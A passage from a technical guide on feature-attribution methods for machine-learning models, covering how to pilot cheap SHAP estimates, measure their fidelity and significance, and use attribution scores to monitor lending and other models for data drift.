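An analyst can run a small pilot on a particular model to check whether a low-compute estimate is accurate enough for it. Published comparisons are not enough to decide this because the results vary so much between models.

### A pilot on a few hundred inputs

1. Draw about 300 inputs. For example, take 200 at random from recent cases and pick 100 from rare groups and high-stakes cases, such as applicants close to the cut-off for denial.
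2. Compute the cheap scores for all of them.
3. Compute an expensive reference for the same inputs, with the same baseline or background rows and the same output. If one method explains a probability and the other explains log-odds, their scores will differ even when both are exact.
4. Repeat the reference with a new random seed.
5. Compare the cheap scores with the reference, separately for the random cases and for each special group.

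In the reference case, KernelSHAP with default settings takes 225 seconds per input, so two runs on 300 inputs take about 38 hours. Leave-one-out scores for the same inputs take 50 minutes. For tree models, TreeSHAP can compute the reference scores exactly, so step 4 is unnecessary.

Step 4 shows how much of the disagreement comes from noise in the reference itself. If the two reference runs have independent noise, then

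squared error of the cheap score ≈ D(cheap, reference) − ½ D(reference, repeat)

where D is the average squared difference between two sets of scores. If D is 0.50 between the cheap scores and the reference and 0.20 between the two reference runs, the cheap score's squared error is about 0.40, a typical error of 0.63 points. Any bias that both reference runs share stays hidden.

Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, measured this kind of noise by running LIME and KernelSHAP 50 times on each of 100 inputs and comparing the lists of top features. On a dataset with ten features, KernelSHAP returned the same list every time because it had enough samples to cover every subset of features. On datasets with 15, 30 and 279 features, its lists varied, and it was not generally more stable than LIME.

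Each special group needs enough cases of its own. If the quick estimate's top feature is correct for all 300 inputs, the true failure rate is probably below 1%. But if all 30 inputs from a rare group pass, that group's failure rate could still be nearly 10%.

### Four measures of fidelity

The right measure depends on how the scores will be used. The last column compares the leave-one-out scores of the four-feature example (0, 0, 7 and 4) with the Shapley values (5, 5, 5 and 2).

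| Measure | Calculation | Suits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error | Square root of the average squared difference | Uses that need the sizes of the scores | 3.8 points |
| Spearman correlation | Correlation between the two sets of ranks, from −1 to 1 | Uses that need the whole order | −0.27 |
| Top-k overlap | Share of the top k features that appear in both lists | Shortlists | 33% for k = 2, 67% for k = 3 |
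| Sign agreement | Share of features whose scores have the same sign | Direction of effect | 50% or 100% |

Several of these results depend on how we handle ties and zeros. For Spearman correlation, tied features share the average of the ranks they occupy. Features 1, 2 and 3 tie for first place by Shapley value, so each gets rank 2. Features 1 and 2 tie for last place by leave-one-out, so each gets rank 3.5. The top two features by leave-one-out are 3 and 4, but by Shapley value they could be any two of features 1, 2 and 3. The overlap is zero for one of those three pairs and half for the other two, which averages to a third. Sign agreement is 50% if we count zero as its own sign, and 100% if we leave out the zeros.

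Leave-one-out gives the default a score of zero, but an analyst who looked only at the top three features and the signs of the non-zero scores could conclude that it does fairly well here. The 67% overlap in the top three is the lowest possible, since any two sets of three features out of four share at least two. Two random lists of k features out of d share a fraction k/d on average, so an overlap is better than chance only if it exceeds k/d.

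The other measures fail to detect other errors. If a method doubled every Shapley value, it would still get the order, shortlists and signs exactly right, but its root mean squared error would be 4.4 points, worse than that of leave-one-out. If a method ranked 100 features correctly except for swapping the first with the sixth, its Spearman correlation would be 0.9997, but a lender who used it to list five reasons would leave out the most important one.

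### Confidence intervals and tests of rank order

Many inputs will have no compute-intensive reference, but the noise in a sampling method's score can be estimated from the samples themselves. If s is the standard deviation of the changes in output across M random orders, a 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 × s/√M. For feature 1, where s is 5, 100 orders give an interval of about one point either side. This interval doesn't account for bias. Leave-one-out with a fixed baseline has no sampling noise, so its interval would have zero width even though its score for feature 1 differs from the Shapley value by 5 points.

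The way to check whether one feature ranks above another is to test the difference between their scores. If both scores come from the same orders, the difference should be calculated within each order first. For features 1 and 2, whichever comes first in an order gets 10 and the other gets 0, so the difference is always 10 or −10 and its standard deviation is 10. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard deviation of only 7.1, and the test would understate the uncertainty.

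Picking the leader after seeing the scores also raises the error rate. If two features are truly equal, one will still come out ahead, and a one-sided 5% test of the leader against the runner-up will wrongly confirm it 10% of the time. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, correct for this. When the runner-up is the closest rival, their 5% test requires a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors. The procedure then tests second place against everything below it, and continues down the ranking until a test fails. Another version checks only whether the top k features are the right ones, in any order.

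In experiments with neural networks on five datasets, the error rates stayed within the chosen limits, but the rankings were often unstable. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, the 5% test could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs.

In *Confident Feature Ranking*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2024) test every pair of features, correct for the number of tests, and report a range of possible ranks for each feature. A feature's best possible rank is one more than the number of features that clearly beat it, and its worst is the total number of features minus the number it clearly beats. If A clearly beats B and C, but B and C can't be clearly separated, A has rank 1 and the other two have ranks 2 to 3. The method is for global scores, which average over many cases, and it assumes that each local score is exact. The same calculation should work for one prediction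 if each random order is treated as a case.

### When to stop sampling

Suppose features A, B and C have estimated scores of 12, 5 and 4.5, and the sampled changes have a standard deviation of 5 for each. When each feature has its own random coalitions, Goldwasser and Hooker estimate the number of samples per feature needed to separate features i and j as

n = (1.96 / gap)² × (sᵢ² + sⱼ²)

Separating A from B takes (1.96/7)² × 50, or about four samples. Separating B from C takes (1.96/0.5)² × 50, or about 770 samples. In practice the first batch has to be larger than four, because the method also has to estimate the standard deviations. Goldwasser and Hooker started with 100 samples in one test, which would be enough to establish A's rank without further sampling.

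Even 770 samples may not be enough for B and C. If the true gap is 0.5, the test has only a 50% chance of passing with 770 samples, and raising that to 80% takes about 1,570. Each sample needs two coalition values, which take 0.2 seconds in the reference case, so taking 1,570 samples for each feature takes about ten minutes. None of this sampling is necessary if the decision depends only on A, or if B and C will both appear on the list anyway.

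The program would never stop sampling if two features were equally important, as the two default records are. The analyst should therefore decide beforehand how large a difference matters, and report a tie once the interval for the difference is narrower than that but still includes zero.

Testing after every batch and stopping at the first success also raises the error rate, because each test is another chance to be wrong. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two remedies. SPRT-SHAP uses a stricter test that stays valid however often the program checks. StableSHAP discards the samples for a pair of features it can't separate and draws a new set of the size the formula suggests. On one input from a census dataset, it used only the first 100 samples for the feature that clearly ranked first and drew more for features whose places near the top were uncertain.

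### Deletion and insertion tests

Deletion and insertion tests can also check a ranking directly on the model, without a Shapley reference. A deletion test removes the features one at a time, starting with the one ranked most important, and records the output after each step. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly, so a lower average output is better. An insertion test starts from the baseline and restores the features in the same order, so a higher average is better. With 100 features, either test requires 100 coalition values, which take ten seconds to compute in the reference case.

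Images have far more features, but the test doesn't need every step. A bound in Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, implies that about 185 randomly chosen steps are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 95% probability, if outputs lie between 0 and 1. This number doesn't depend on how many pixels the image has.

The four-feature example gives these averages:

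| Order of features | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out: 3, 4, 1, 2 | 7.5 | 11 |
| Shapley, with ties broken as 3, 1, 2, 4 | 5 | 11.5 |
| Shapley, with ties broken as 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6 | 12.5 |
| 1, 3, 4, 2 | 9.25 | 14.25 |

The Shapley orders score better than leave-one-out on both tests, but the margin depends on how we break the ties. The order 1, 3, 4, 2 has the best possible insertion score but a worse deletion score than leave-one-out. An order scores well on insertion if it restores one default record early and leaves its duplicate until last, but it scores well on deletion if it removes both records early. A ranking can therefore do badly on one test because it is suited to the other.

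The tests also favour methods that remove features the same way the test does. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove this for linear models in *Back to the Baseline*. If the test sets removed features to zero, the best methods include occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. If it adds random noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad are best. Suppose the output is 3x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 5, so x₂ matters more. Adding noise that averages ½ changes the output by 1.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, so x₁ matters more.

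Picard and colleagues found the same sensitivity in an image classifier. They ran deletion tests on more than 15 methods, and the ranking depended heavily on what replaced the deleted parts of the image. Insertion tests gave steadier rankings, but 80% of the score came from images unlike anything in the training data. Picard and colleagues think the rankings are steady because a method scores well mostly by quickly making the image look normal again.

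Other studies support this. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) suggests that some poor scores arose because the explanations treated zero as "absent" while the test filled in random values. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) ranked eight methods by removing either the most or the least important pixels first. The two rankings had a correlation of about zero when the researchers replaced missing pixels with a fixed value, but became consistent when they estimated those pixels from their neighbours and added a little noise.

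Deletion and insertion tests can work well under some conditions. *AttributionLab* (2023) used artificial tasks where the researchers knew which pixels mattered, and the test results closely matched what they knew. Pixels in those images were either 0 or 1, so a removed pixel probably looked like any other.

A method designed to score well on one of these tests should also be checked on another. The noise-based ranking from Gajewski and colleagues beat SHAP on the perturbation measure it was built for, but lost the retraining test described earlier. Møller and colleagues trained a network to maximise the insertion score, and report that its explanations also did well on other measures. In a pilot, the test should replace features in the same way as the method that produced the scores. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) also recommends including a random ranking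 for comparison.

### Disagreement between methods

Analysts often compare several explanation methods instead of running a pilot. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always use more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared mainly about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. Nearly all thought that the sizes of scores from different methods could not be compared.

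Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets. For a neural network that predicts criminal risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on several inputs. The methods appeared to agree more on the top five features, but even two random lists of five out of seven share 71% of their features on average. On news articles, most pairs gave the same word the same rank less than 10% of the time.

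The methods disagreed because they were measuring different things. Noise explains little of the disagreement, because the researchers used enough samples for the scores to settle, and the KernelSHAP values for the seven-feature model were exact. Gradient times input agreed well with Integrated Gradients, which also multiplies by the change in the input, and plain gradients agreed well with SmoothGrad. On images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored the same regions, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

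In a separate survey, people shown conflicting explanations often chose the method whose theory they preferred or the result that matched their intuition. The paper's widely quoted figure, that 86% either use arbitrary rules to resolve disagreements or don't know how to resolve them, comes from only 14 respondents.

Later work has tried to reduce or explain the disagreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that different methods give more similar scores. This makes the explanations less confusing, but it changes the model, and two methods can agree and both be misleading. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to different choices of baseline, value function and perturbation, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. An analyst can start by using the same baseline and output for both methods. If the scores still differ after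 enough sampling, the methods are measuring different things, and a vote between them won't show which measurement is relevant.

### Questions the scores cannot answer

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied whether scores can show how a model responds when a feature changes, such as whether raising an applicant's income would increase or decrease the output. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

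Take two possible ways the output could respond as one feature moves near its current value, such as rising and falling. A user sees only the scores and has to decide which is true. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models that rise, that the user correctly answers "rising". Specificity is the same for "falling". The theorem says that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the scores and flips a coin gets 50% for both, which already reaches this limit. The theorem requires that the feature can vary continuously, that the baseline includes values outside the range in question, and that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition.

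The proof constructs models that behave differently near the input but have the same scores. Suppose two models use a single feature, with a value of 1 and a baseline of 0. The first model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while the second's rises to 2 at the halfway point and then falls to 1. A complete method has to give the feature a score of 1 in both models, yet a small increase in the feature raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Leave-one-out is not complete in general, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but it also gives a score of 1 in both models.

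The theorem is a worst case over all the models in the set, and trained models could be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested small neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They moved one feature at a time within 10% of its range to find the true answers, then tried to predict these from the scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. (The image test was hard on SHAP, which scored blocks of pixels while the questions concerned single ones.)

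Running the model on changed inputs answers such questions directly. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the output can't change by more than L per unit of the feature, n random tries within a distance δ detect a change of at least ε with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and a change of 0.01, five tries give a 92% chance of detection. Ten features that may change together need about 20,000 tries, because the number grows exponentially with the number of features. In the reference case that is still only 20 seconds, less than a tenth of the time KernelSHAP takes for one explanation with its default settings.

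Close agreement with SHAP therefore doesn't show that a score that takes little compute is useful. Even SHAP's exact values would give the feature the same score in the rising and falling models above, so they wouldn't help in advising an applicant whether to raise it. A score can also disagree with SHAP and still be right for its purpose. For example, the leave-one-out score of zero correctly measures the effect of deleting just one of the two default records.

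The pilot can test for this too, if the analyst writes down the question the scores will be used to answer and runs the model to get the true answer for each input. Raising ten features one at a time on all 300 inputs takes 3,000 evaluations, or three seconds. The analyst can then count how often the estimated scores and the reference scores each predict the right direction. If the reference scores do no better than chance, making the estimated scores match them more closely won't help.

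## Monitoring many predictions for drift

A lender may have to wait a year or more to learn which borrowers default, so it can't immediately check whether its model is still accurate. Until then, it can monitor the inputs, the predictions and the local importance scores for drift. The scores don't change when a feature that the model ignores drifts, and they can show which features drove a change in the predictions.

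### Comparing two windows

A program that monitors scores usually works like this:

1. Score a reference window, meaning a set of cases from a time when the model worked well, such as held-out test data.
2. Score a live window, such as last week's predictions, with the same method, baseline and settings.
3. Summarise the scores in each window, for example by averaging each feature's absolute score.
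4. Measure the distance between the two summaries.
5. Raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

Microsoft's guide *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* advises users to keep the windows from overlapping, since shared cases would make them look more alike than they are. To set the threshold, an analyst can compare pairs of windows from the reference period and measure how much the summaries differ when nothing has changed.

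Instead of storing every score, the program can keep a count and a total for each hour and merge them to get the average over any longer period. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022) describes a service that can do this. With enough predictions, even a trivial shift is statistically significant, so the service's drift tests check whether two averages differ by more than an amount the user chooses.

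### SageMaker's ranking comparison

Amazon SageMaker, the machine-learning platform of Amazon Web Services (AWS), compares the order of the features in the two windows. It uses normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure that search-engine researchers use to grade rankings. Let a(f) be the overall score of feature f in the training data, f₁, f₂, … the features in order of their training scores, and f′₁, f′₂, … the same features in order of their live scores. Then

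NDCG = Σ [a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)] / Σ [a(fᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)]

The result is 1 if the order hasn't changed, and it falls furthest when features with high training scores drop down the ranking. SageMaker raises an alarm below 0.90. The guide AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* gives the example of a college admissions model:

| Feature | Score in training data | Score in live data |
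|---|---|---|
| SAT score | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| School grades | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Class rank | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The order has reversed. The top of the formula is 0.05/1 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.70/2 = 0.715, and the bottom is 0.70/1 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.05/2 = 1.040. The NDCG is therefore 0.69, which triggers the alarm.

The formula misses many smaller changes. If only the SAT score and school grades swapped places, the NDCG would be 0.93, which would not trigger an alarm even though the most important feature had changed. The live scores affect the result only through their order, so if the SAT score's importance fell from 0.70 to 0.51 while the others stayed the same, the NDCG would still be 1.

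The NDCG is robust to noise. If two features have training scores of 0.50 and 0.49, noise can easily swap their ranks, but the swap lowers the NDCG by less than 0.01.

### What the main cloud services offer

AWS closed its monitoring service and SageMaker Clarify, the tool that computes the scores, to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using both, but AWS doesn't plan any new features. AWS's *Clarify availability change* points users to open-source monitoring tools and SHAP instead. According to Nigenda and colleagues, Clarify gets its SHAP scores by calling the deployed model, which suggests it uses an estimator that needs only the model's outputs, such as KernelSHAP.

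In 2025, Microsoft also offered NDCG monitoring for models that use tabular data. The feature was still in preview, and Microsoft advised against using it in production. The service overview didn't name an estimator.

In 2025, Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* described a service that compared each feature's live scores with its scores from the training data or an earlier period. By default, it raised an alarm when the statistical distance between the two exceeded 0.3 for any feature. Scores are numbers even when the feature is a category, so the same distance works for incomes and job titles. Users can also add up the scores of related features and monitor the total, which helps when the features are near-duplicates and their individual scores shift back and forth.

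For tabular models, Google Cloud estimates Shapley values with a method called Sampled Shapley. According to Google Cloud's *Feature attributions for classification and regression*, users can make the estimates more precise by sampling more paths, or random orders of the features. They can also choose what share of prediction requests to log for monitoring. A user with limited computing power therefore has to choose between scoring more predictions and scoring each one more precisely.

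### Many rough scores or a few precise ones

Suppose a program can use B model evaluations for each window and spends m of them on each prediction, so that it scores B/m predictions. Let σ² be the variance of a feature's exact scores across predictions, and τ²/m the variance of the noise in a score estimated from m evaluations. If the estimator is unbiased and its errors are independent, each estimated score has a variance of σ² + τ²/m. Dividing by the number of predictions gives

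variance of the average score = (σ² + τ²/m) / (B/m) = (mσ² + τ²) / B

The noise contributes τ²/B no matter how the program divides its evaluations among predictions. The other term grows with m, because using more evaluations on each prediction leaves fewer predictions to average over. The average is therefore most accurate when the program uses as few evaluations per prediction as the estimator allows and scores as many predictions as possible.

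The table uses σ² = 1, τ² = 100 and B = 100,000, which takes 100 seconds at the reference speed. The last column assumes normally distributed noise.

| Evaluations per prediction | Predictions scored | Standard error of the average score | Average absolute score if the exact score is always 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.033 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.045 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.105 | 0.25 |

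If a feature's average score rises by 0.15 between two such windows, the change is 3.2 standard errors with ten evaluations per prediction but only 1.0 with 1,000. The program would probably detect it in the first case and miss it in the second.

Permutation sampling can benefit from this. With 100 features and a fixed baseline, one random order takes about 100 evaluations, the same as leave-one-out. The scores from one order are too noisy to explain a single decision. In the four-feature example, Feature 1's score is off by 5 points with any single order. But averaging over 10,000 similar applicants, each with a new random order, reduces the standard error to 0.05. For monitoring averages, one order per prediction therefore avoids the bias of leave-one-out without extra evaluations.

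A window may contain too few predictions to use up the budget this way. With 500 predictions, the program can run 200 evaluations on each, which gives a standard error of 0.055. Exact scores would lower it only to 0.045.

The errors also have to be independent. If the program reuses the same few random orders for every prediction, a feature's errors can all have the same sign, and averaging won't remove them. Sharing a background sample is less of a problem if both windows use the same one. In a linear model, for instance, an unrepresentative sample shifts all of a feature's scores by the same amount, and the shift cancels when we subtract one window's average from the other's.

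### Absolute scores and noise

Many monitoring programs average absolute scores, because positive and negative scores would otherwise cancel. In the earlier linear model of missed payments, a feature's background scores average to zero across all applicants, however important the feature is. AWS's guide *Create a SHAP Baseline for Models in Production* lists the mean absolute score, the median and the mean squared score as possible summaries.

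Taking absolute values turns noise into bias. If a feature's exact score is always 0, its noisy estimates are positive about half the time and negative the other half, so they average to zero, but their absolute values average to more than zero. With ten evaluations per prediction, such a feature has an average absolute score of 2.5 (last column of the table), and scoring more predictions doesn't lower it.

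Noise raises the average absolute score, so using fewer evaluations for the live window than for the reference window can cause false alarms. With 1,000 evaluations per prediction in the reference window and ten in the live window, the average rises from 0.25 to 2.5 without any drift. Using the same settings for both windows prevents this, but noise can still hide real changes. If the exact score rises from 0 to 1 for every prediction, the average absolute score rises from 0.25 to 1.0 with 1,000 evaluations per prediction, but only from 2.5 to 2.6 with ten.

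Squared scores are easier to correct. The program can estimate each score twice, using separate random samples, and multiply the two estimates. Their errors are independent, so the average product is an unbiased estimate of the average squared score.

### Bias that hides a change

Averaging doesn't remove bias, but a constant bias doesn't affect the measured drift. If leave-one-out overstates a feature's score by 2 points in both windows, the difference between the two scores is still correct. The difference becomes wrong when the bias changes along with the data.

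Suppose nobody in the reference window has either of the two redundant default records from the four-feature example, and everybody in the live window has both.

| | Neither record | Both records | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output from features 1 and 2 | 0 | 10 | +10 |
| Leave-one-out scores | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | None |
| Shapley values | 0 and 0 | 5 and 5 | +5 each |

Leave-one-out misses the change completely, even with a million predictions. The two-sided average and single random orders both detect it.

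A lender that already uses leave-one-out could still catch this by monitoring its predictions, which would show the 10-point rise but not its source. It could also monitor the gap between the sum of the leave-one-out scores and the total change in output. Here the gap goes from 0 to −10, which shows that redundant features have become active.

### Comparing whole distributions of scores

*Explanation Shift* replaces the ranking comparison with a classifier, a second model trained to distinguish live scores from reference scores. The method labels each case's set of scores 0 if it comes from the reference window and 1 if it comes from the live window, then trains the classifier on part of the data and tests it on the rest. The test measures the AUC, the probability that the classifier rates a random live case higher than a random reference case. An AUC of 0.5 means that the classifier separates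 the two groups no better than chance. If the classifier is linear, its coefficients show which features' scores have changed.

The paper uses artificial data to show how simpler monitors can fail:

| Change in the data | Test of each input | Test of predictions | Test of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features become correlated, and the model multiplies them | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| A feature that doesn't affect the outcome shifts | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
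| One feature rises, another falls, and the model adds them | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |

In the first case, the correlation between the two features rose from 0 to 0.2 while each feature kept the same distribution. With 50,000 cases per window, tests of the individual features found nothing unusual, but tests of their Shapley values gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. Each Shapley value is half the product of the two features, so when the average product rose from 0 to 0.2, the average Shapley value rose from 0 to 0.1.

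Whether a new correlation between features changes the distribution of their scores depends on the model and on how the scores replace missing features. In a linear model with background replacement, each feature's score depends only on that feature's value, so a new correlation leaves the distribution of each score unchanged. With conditional replacement, which the study used for linear models, the scores do respond to correlation.

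None of these tests can detect a change in how the inputs relate to the right answer. If a recession doubled the default rate among applicants with the same records as before, the inputs, predictions and scores would all stay the same. Only the labels, here the actual defaults, would show that the model had become less accurate.

### Experiments with growing shifts

In *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, a doctoral thesis that extends this work, Mougan Navarro (2025) compared several monitors as a shift grew stronger. The synthetic test used boosted trees trained to predict x₁x₂ + x₃, and the shift was an increasing correlation between x₁ and x₂. The other tests used census data on income, and the shift was a growing share of live data from a demographic group missing from the training data. The table shows the correlation between each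 monitor's reading and the strength of the shift, where 1 is perfect.

| Monitor | Synthetic shift | New group, logistic regression | New group, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on scores | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| NDCG of score rankings | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Distance between predictions | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Classifier on predictions | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Separate test of each input | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
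| Classifier on inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The classifier on scores did well in all three tests, and NDCG was among the weaker methods each time. But on the census data, testing each input did as well as the classifier and required no scores. The distance between predictions was also nearly as good in all three tests. The main reason to monitor scores is therefore to learn which features caused these shifts, rather than to detect them.

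The classifier trained on inputs may have done poorly in the synthetic test because it was too simple. The classifier trained on scores was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. If the input classifier was also a logistic regression, it could not detect a new correlation between features whose averages stayed the same. A more flexible classifier might have done much better.

The correlations also don't measure false alarms. A monitor can track the strength of a shift closely and still be too noisy to detect small shifts, or regularly raise an alarm when nothing has changed.

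The AUC can be modest even when the data has drifted. In another test, half of the live data came from a new group, and the classifier on scores had an AUC between 0.52 and 0.625, depending on the model and the type of classifier. Whether an AUC of 0.6 is meaningful depends on the number of cases. With n cases from each window and no drift, the standard error of the AUC is about 1/√(6n), which is 0.04 for n = 100 and 0.013 for n = 1,000.

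Noise in the scores makes a fixed AUC threshold even less suitable. Suppose a feature's exact scores are normally distributed and rise by 1, with the same variances and budget as before. If all the scored cases can go into the test, the results are:

| Evaluations per prediction | Cases per window | AUC | Standard errors above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.58 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.75 | 6 |

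The rough scores give a lower AUC but much stronger evidence of drift. An alarm set at an AUC of 0.6 would detect the shift only with precise scores, while one based on standard errors would detect it with either.

### Stable rankings while error rates rise

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, argue that SHAP scores can look stable while a model gets worse. They trained random forests and boosted trees on five datasets, then changed the test data by adding random noise or rescaling and shifting the features. They also trained models on household spending data from 2017 to 2019 and tested them on data from 2020, when the pandemic had changed people's spending. In each case they ranked the features by average absolute TreeSHAP score and compared the top three, five and ten before and after the data changed.

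Their most striking result comes from COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. They shifted age and race and measured a random forest's false positive rate, the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the model wrongly flagged.

| Group | Original data | Small shift | Large shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected group | 37.8% | 44.5% | 70.4% |
| Privileged group | 10.2% | 13.2% | 36.2% |

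The large shift lowered accuracy by only about 4 percentage points in each group, so it was hard to detect from overall accuracy. Age wasn't among TreeSHAP's top five features before or after the shift. Zafar and colleagues conclude that an auditor who relied on stable SHAP rankings would wrongly approve the model.

But the TreeSHAP scores must have changed, because each person's scores add up to the model's prediction minus a constant, and some predictions had to rise for the false positive rate to rise. Zafar and colleagues attribute the stability to local methods testing artificial inputs near each case, but TreeSHAP doesn't do this, although LIME does. More likely, reducing thousands of scores to a list of five features hid the change.

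The rankings were also less stable than the paper's main conclusion suggests. The same five features stayed on top in 15 of its 22 comparisons, but they kept the same order in only nine. In seven of those nine, the model's AUC fell by less than 1.5 points, so a stable ranking was reasonable. In the other two, AUC fell by 6 and 10 points, and the top-five list did not reveal a real problem, although the top-ten list changed in both.

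Changes in feature order are hard to interpret because the measure counts the share of positions that still hold the same feature. If two of the top three features swap places, agreement falls to 33%, whether their scores were far apart or almost equal. If the third feature moves to first place and pushes the others down, agreement falls to zero. NDCG handles near-ties much better.

Zafar and colleagues recommend combining TreeSHAP with three other signals:

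- a decision tree that imitates the model, retrained on each window
- a classifier that tries to tell live inputs from reference inputs
- an estimate of performance based on the model's confidence

The system raises an alarm if any one signal crosses its threshold. It did so in all 22 comparisons, including one where the model's AUC was 75.7% both before and after the change. The paper doesn't test the system on windows without drift, and it acknowledges that the system could produce too many false alarms. The decision tree is a particular concern because retraining on a new sample can change its top features even when the data haven't drifted.

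### Rough scores and rough summaries

A monitor can miss drift because its scores are inaccurate or because its summary of them leaves out the change. The experiments give much clearer evidence about summaries. On Mougan Navarro's synthetic shift, the classifier and NDCG both used SHAP scores for the same model, but the classifier's correlation with the shift was 0.99 and NDCG's was 0.52. FMMO's top-five lists came from TreeSHAP, which has no sampling noise, so a more precise estimator would not have improved them.

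The evidence about estimators is weaker. Mougan Navarro repeated the synthetic test and one of the census tests with LIME instead of TreeSHAP. Monitoring detected the shifts about equally well with either method, though LIME took far longer. This suggests that monitoring can work with different kinds of scores. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of estimation error, because LIME and TreeSHAP measure different quantities.

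Zafar and colleagues left LIME out of their study because they would not have known whether a change in its scores came from drift or from random sampling. That is a good reason not to compare two single explanations, but averaging over a large window removes much of the noise. Scoring the reference window twice with different random seeds would show how much noise remains.

None of these experiments varied only the accuracy of the estimator. A direct test would keep the windows, the baseline and the summary fixed, and change only the number of evaluations per prediction. After a monitor misses drift, an analyst can run a small version of this test by rescoring a few hundred cases from each window with a more precise method. If the original summary now shows the drift, the estimator was too imprecise, but if only a more detailed summary shows it, the more precise scores were unnecessary.

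### Tracing a change to its features

An alarm based on scores doesn't show how much each feature contributed to the change in predictions. Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin (2021) calculate these contributions directly in *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift*. They treat the drift as the output to explain, pair each live row with a reference row, and switch different combinations of features from their reference values to their live values.

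They give a small example in which the model's output is xz + y + z:

| Row | Reference x, y, z | Reference output | Live x, y, z | Live output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3, 1, 2 | 9 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 1, 2, 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 15 | 2, 3, 1 | 6 |

Each feature takes the values 1, 2 and 3 in both windows, so testing each input separately finds no drift. But the average output falls from 8.67 to 7.67. Moving only x to its live values lowers the average by 1, as does moving only z or moving both. The Shapley values are therefore −0.5 for x, −0.5 for z and 0 for y. Leave-one-out gives all three features zero, because restoring either x or z alone to its reference values leaves the average at 7.67.

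The result depends on how live rows are paired with reference rows. In practice the two windows contain different people, so there is no natural pairing. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024) uses optimal transport, which finds the pairing with the smallest total distance between live and reference inputs. Each live row then has its own baseline, and the calculation works like fixed-baseline replacement.

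Explanatory Performance Estimation, a method from Decker and colleagues, divides the estimated change in the model's error among the features, instead of the change in its predictions. They think this is more useful because it's unclear when drift in ordinary importance scores reliably signals worse performance. An important feature can shift without harming a model that handles the new values well. Knowing which shift caused the harm also helps in choosing a fix, since retraining the model won't repair a broken sensor.

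Without labels, a monitoring method has to estimate the model's error rate, and no method can do this for every kind of drift. One option is to use the model's own probabilities. For example, a lender's model might predict that an applicant will repay whenever the risk of default is below 50%. If 30% of applicants with a predicted risk of 30% default, the expected error rate for those applicants is 30%. But this works only if the probabilities are still accurate on the live data, and drift can make them inaccurate.

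## Explaining a single alert or decision

A program that monitors thousands of predictions can use rough scores because averaging them removes most of the noise. But a fraud analyst who opens one alert, or an applicant who receives one notice, sees a single set of scores whose errors have not been averaged out.

### How often noise reverses two features

Suppose two features have exact scores of 5.0 and 4.5, and each estimate carries independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the two estimates then averages 0.5 and has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) = 1.41. The features come out in the wrong order whenever this difference falls below zero, which has a probability of

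Φ(−0.5 / 1.41) = Φ(−0.35) ≈ 36%

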